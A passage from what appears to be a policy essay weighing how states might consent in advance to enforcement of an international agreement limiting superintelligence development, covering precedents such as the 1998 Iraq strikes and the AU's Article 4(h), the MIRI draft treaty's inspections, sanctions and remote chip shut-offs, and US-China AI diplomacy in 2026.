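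The 1998 bombing of Iraq, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, is also a warning that states can act on a suspicion that is reasonable but wrong. The attackers said they were reducing Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction, and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. But American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile of chemical weapons in 1991.

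The AU's leaders also argued about whether the grave circumstances existed, and clear findings did not persuade them to act. With AI, the larger risk is intervention on unsound evidence. A state that is losing the race has a motive to find "credible evidence" against the state in the lead, since a strike would slow its rival whether or not the evidence was sound.

### Giving up an advantage

Article 4(h) required governments to give up the freedom to commit atrocities, which few would publicly defend, whereas an AI treaty would require them to give up a source of wealth and military strength. Finke puts the American lead over China in AI at around seven months. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the disadvantages of their proposed agreement. Americans who think superintelligence is distant or controllable would see this loss and no benefit in return.

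Chinese leaders would have different doubts. A freeze would free them from a race in which they are behind, but it would put American inspectors in their data centres. In both countries a future government might change its mind. Finke expects signatories to want a realistic way out, because views about AI change quickly, and warns that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. He recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, rather than the twelve in the MIRI draft. He bases this figure on the fastest construction of a large data centre to date, so that parties can leave before an outsider overtakes them.

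### What governments accepted in 2026

Governments moved a little towards cooperation on AI in 2026, but not towards enforcement by force. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press titled its report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and places no limit on the government itself.

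Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The two sides planned another exchange by November.

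Scher and colleagues had set out six stages by which the world might reach their agreement. Secure channels between American and Chinese officials belong to the second stage, negotiations on binding limits to the third, and the agreement itself to the fourth. The September announcement fits the second stage reasonably well. That does not mean the later stages will follow, because rivals often set up hotlines so they can keep competing with less risk of an accident.

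Countries with smaller AI industries have not built much enforcement either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the AI safety and evaluation institutes it examined, in countries including Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, has enforcement powers. Where these jurisdictions prohibit some uses of general-purpose AI, they rarely have a way to detect breaches. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. A government whose own institute cannot order a company to stop has not yet had to accept enforcement at home, which is easier than consenting to intervention from abroad. It might still let an international body enforce prohibitions, particularly if it has no large AI company to protect.

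There is little evidence of what the public would accept. Finke finds it plausible that people in the United States and Britain support limits on AI development, and notes that data from most other countries is sparse. People who support limits may still oppose letting a foreign air force impose them. Most Africans surveyed by Afrobarometer preferred non-interference even where human rights were at stake.

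### Inspections, sanctions and shut-offs

Because strikes are so hard to accept, states might agree to something milder. The MIRI draft already contains several milder measures, but it protects the two most important states from some of them:

| Measure in the draft | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it when it is the target? | Could another party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, both of whom must agree | No, if the other refuses approval | No |
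| Challenge inspection | Executive Council, by consensus | Yes | No, though it must approve the inspectors |
| Remote shut-off of chips | Executive Council, by consensus | Yes | No |
| Call for sanctions | Executive Council, by consensus | Yes | No |
| Protective Action | Any party | No | No |

As a result, if China suspected a secret American project, the United States could veto an inspection of the site but not a strike on it. Any sensible treaty would make an inspection easier to authorise than a strike. The website version comes closer to this, since a majority of its 15-member council can order an inspection.

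Inspections are the most plausible form of advance consent, because governments accepted them in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although none has ever requested a challenge inspection. The MIRI draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. It would also continuously monitor declared chips, which may be more useful because monitoring can begin without one government accusing another. Secrecy is the main obstacle, since an inspector who can check what a chip is computing may also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. The draft therefore allows more automated checks and less foreign access at sensitive sites, which would reassure the sites' owners but worry others.

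Sanctions need less consent, because a state can usually restrict its own trade without permission. Advance consent would mean promising not to retaliate, or accepting automatic penalties like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. Either could be effective against a small country. The United States and China would find it harder to keep such a promise to each other. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting its exports of rare earths, which manufacturers around the world depend on, and the two governments then negotiated.

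A shut-off built into chips is the most interesting of the three because a state could not undo it by withdrawing consent. A president can announce that his country no longer consents to foreign troops, but that would not restart a chip that another government had turned off. The November draft lists remote shut-off among the methods the technical body may adopt for cases where it cannot verify what the chips are doing. The website version does not mention remote shut-off.

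Because the Executive Council decides by consensus, this version would let the United States and China keep their own chips running. Scher and colleagues suggest a stronger version in their notes on withdrawal, in which each country could permanently disable the other's large chip clusters. Another option is a licence that several governments must keep renewing. The chip would stop by default if the licence weren't renewed, whereas a kill switch works only if someone decides to use it. Licences would therefore avoid the AU's problem of needing many governments to agree before it can intervene, although one government could refuse to renew for reasons unrelated to AI.

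Such a switch would be far less violent than a strike, and nobody would have to fly over a nuclear-armed country to use it. A state might accept it if its rival accepted the same risk at the same time. But chips increasingly run ordinary services as well as AI research, so whoever held the switch could threaten a large part of an economy in a quarrel over trade or Taiwan. A hacker who gained control of it could do the same. Scher and colleagues think current chips are probably not secure enough, and they cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state. Adding these mechanisms to existing chips might take another year or two.

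In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its H20 chips, made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or turned off remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had a kill switch and argued publicly against building one into any chip. China was objecting to a hidden device that only the other side would control, so it might respond differently to a declared switch that worked in both directions. Still, the episode suggests that Beijing would want to examine the hardware before agreeing, and probably to make its own.

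Even a perfect switch would work only on the chips that had one. A government that wanted to cheat could keep older chips at an undeclared site or make new ones without the switch. The other parties would then have to ask for an inspection and, if the government refused, decide whether to use force without its consent.
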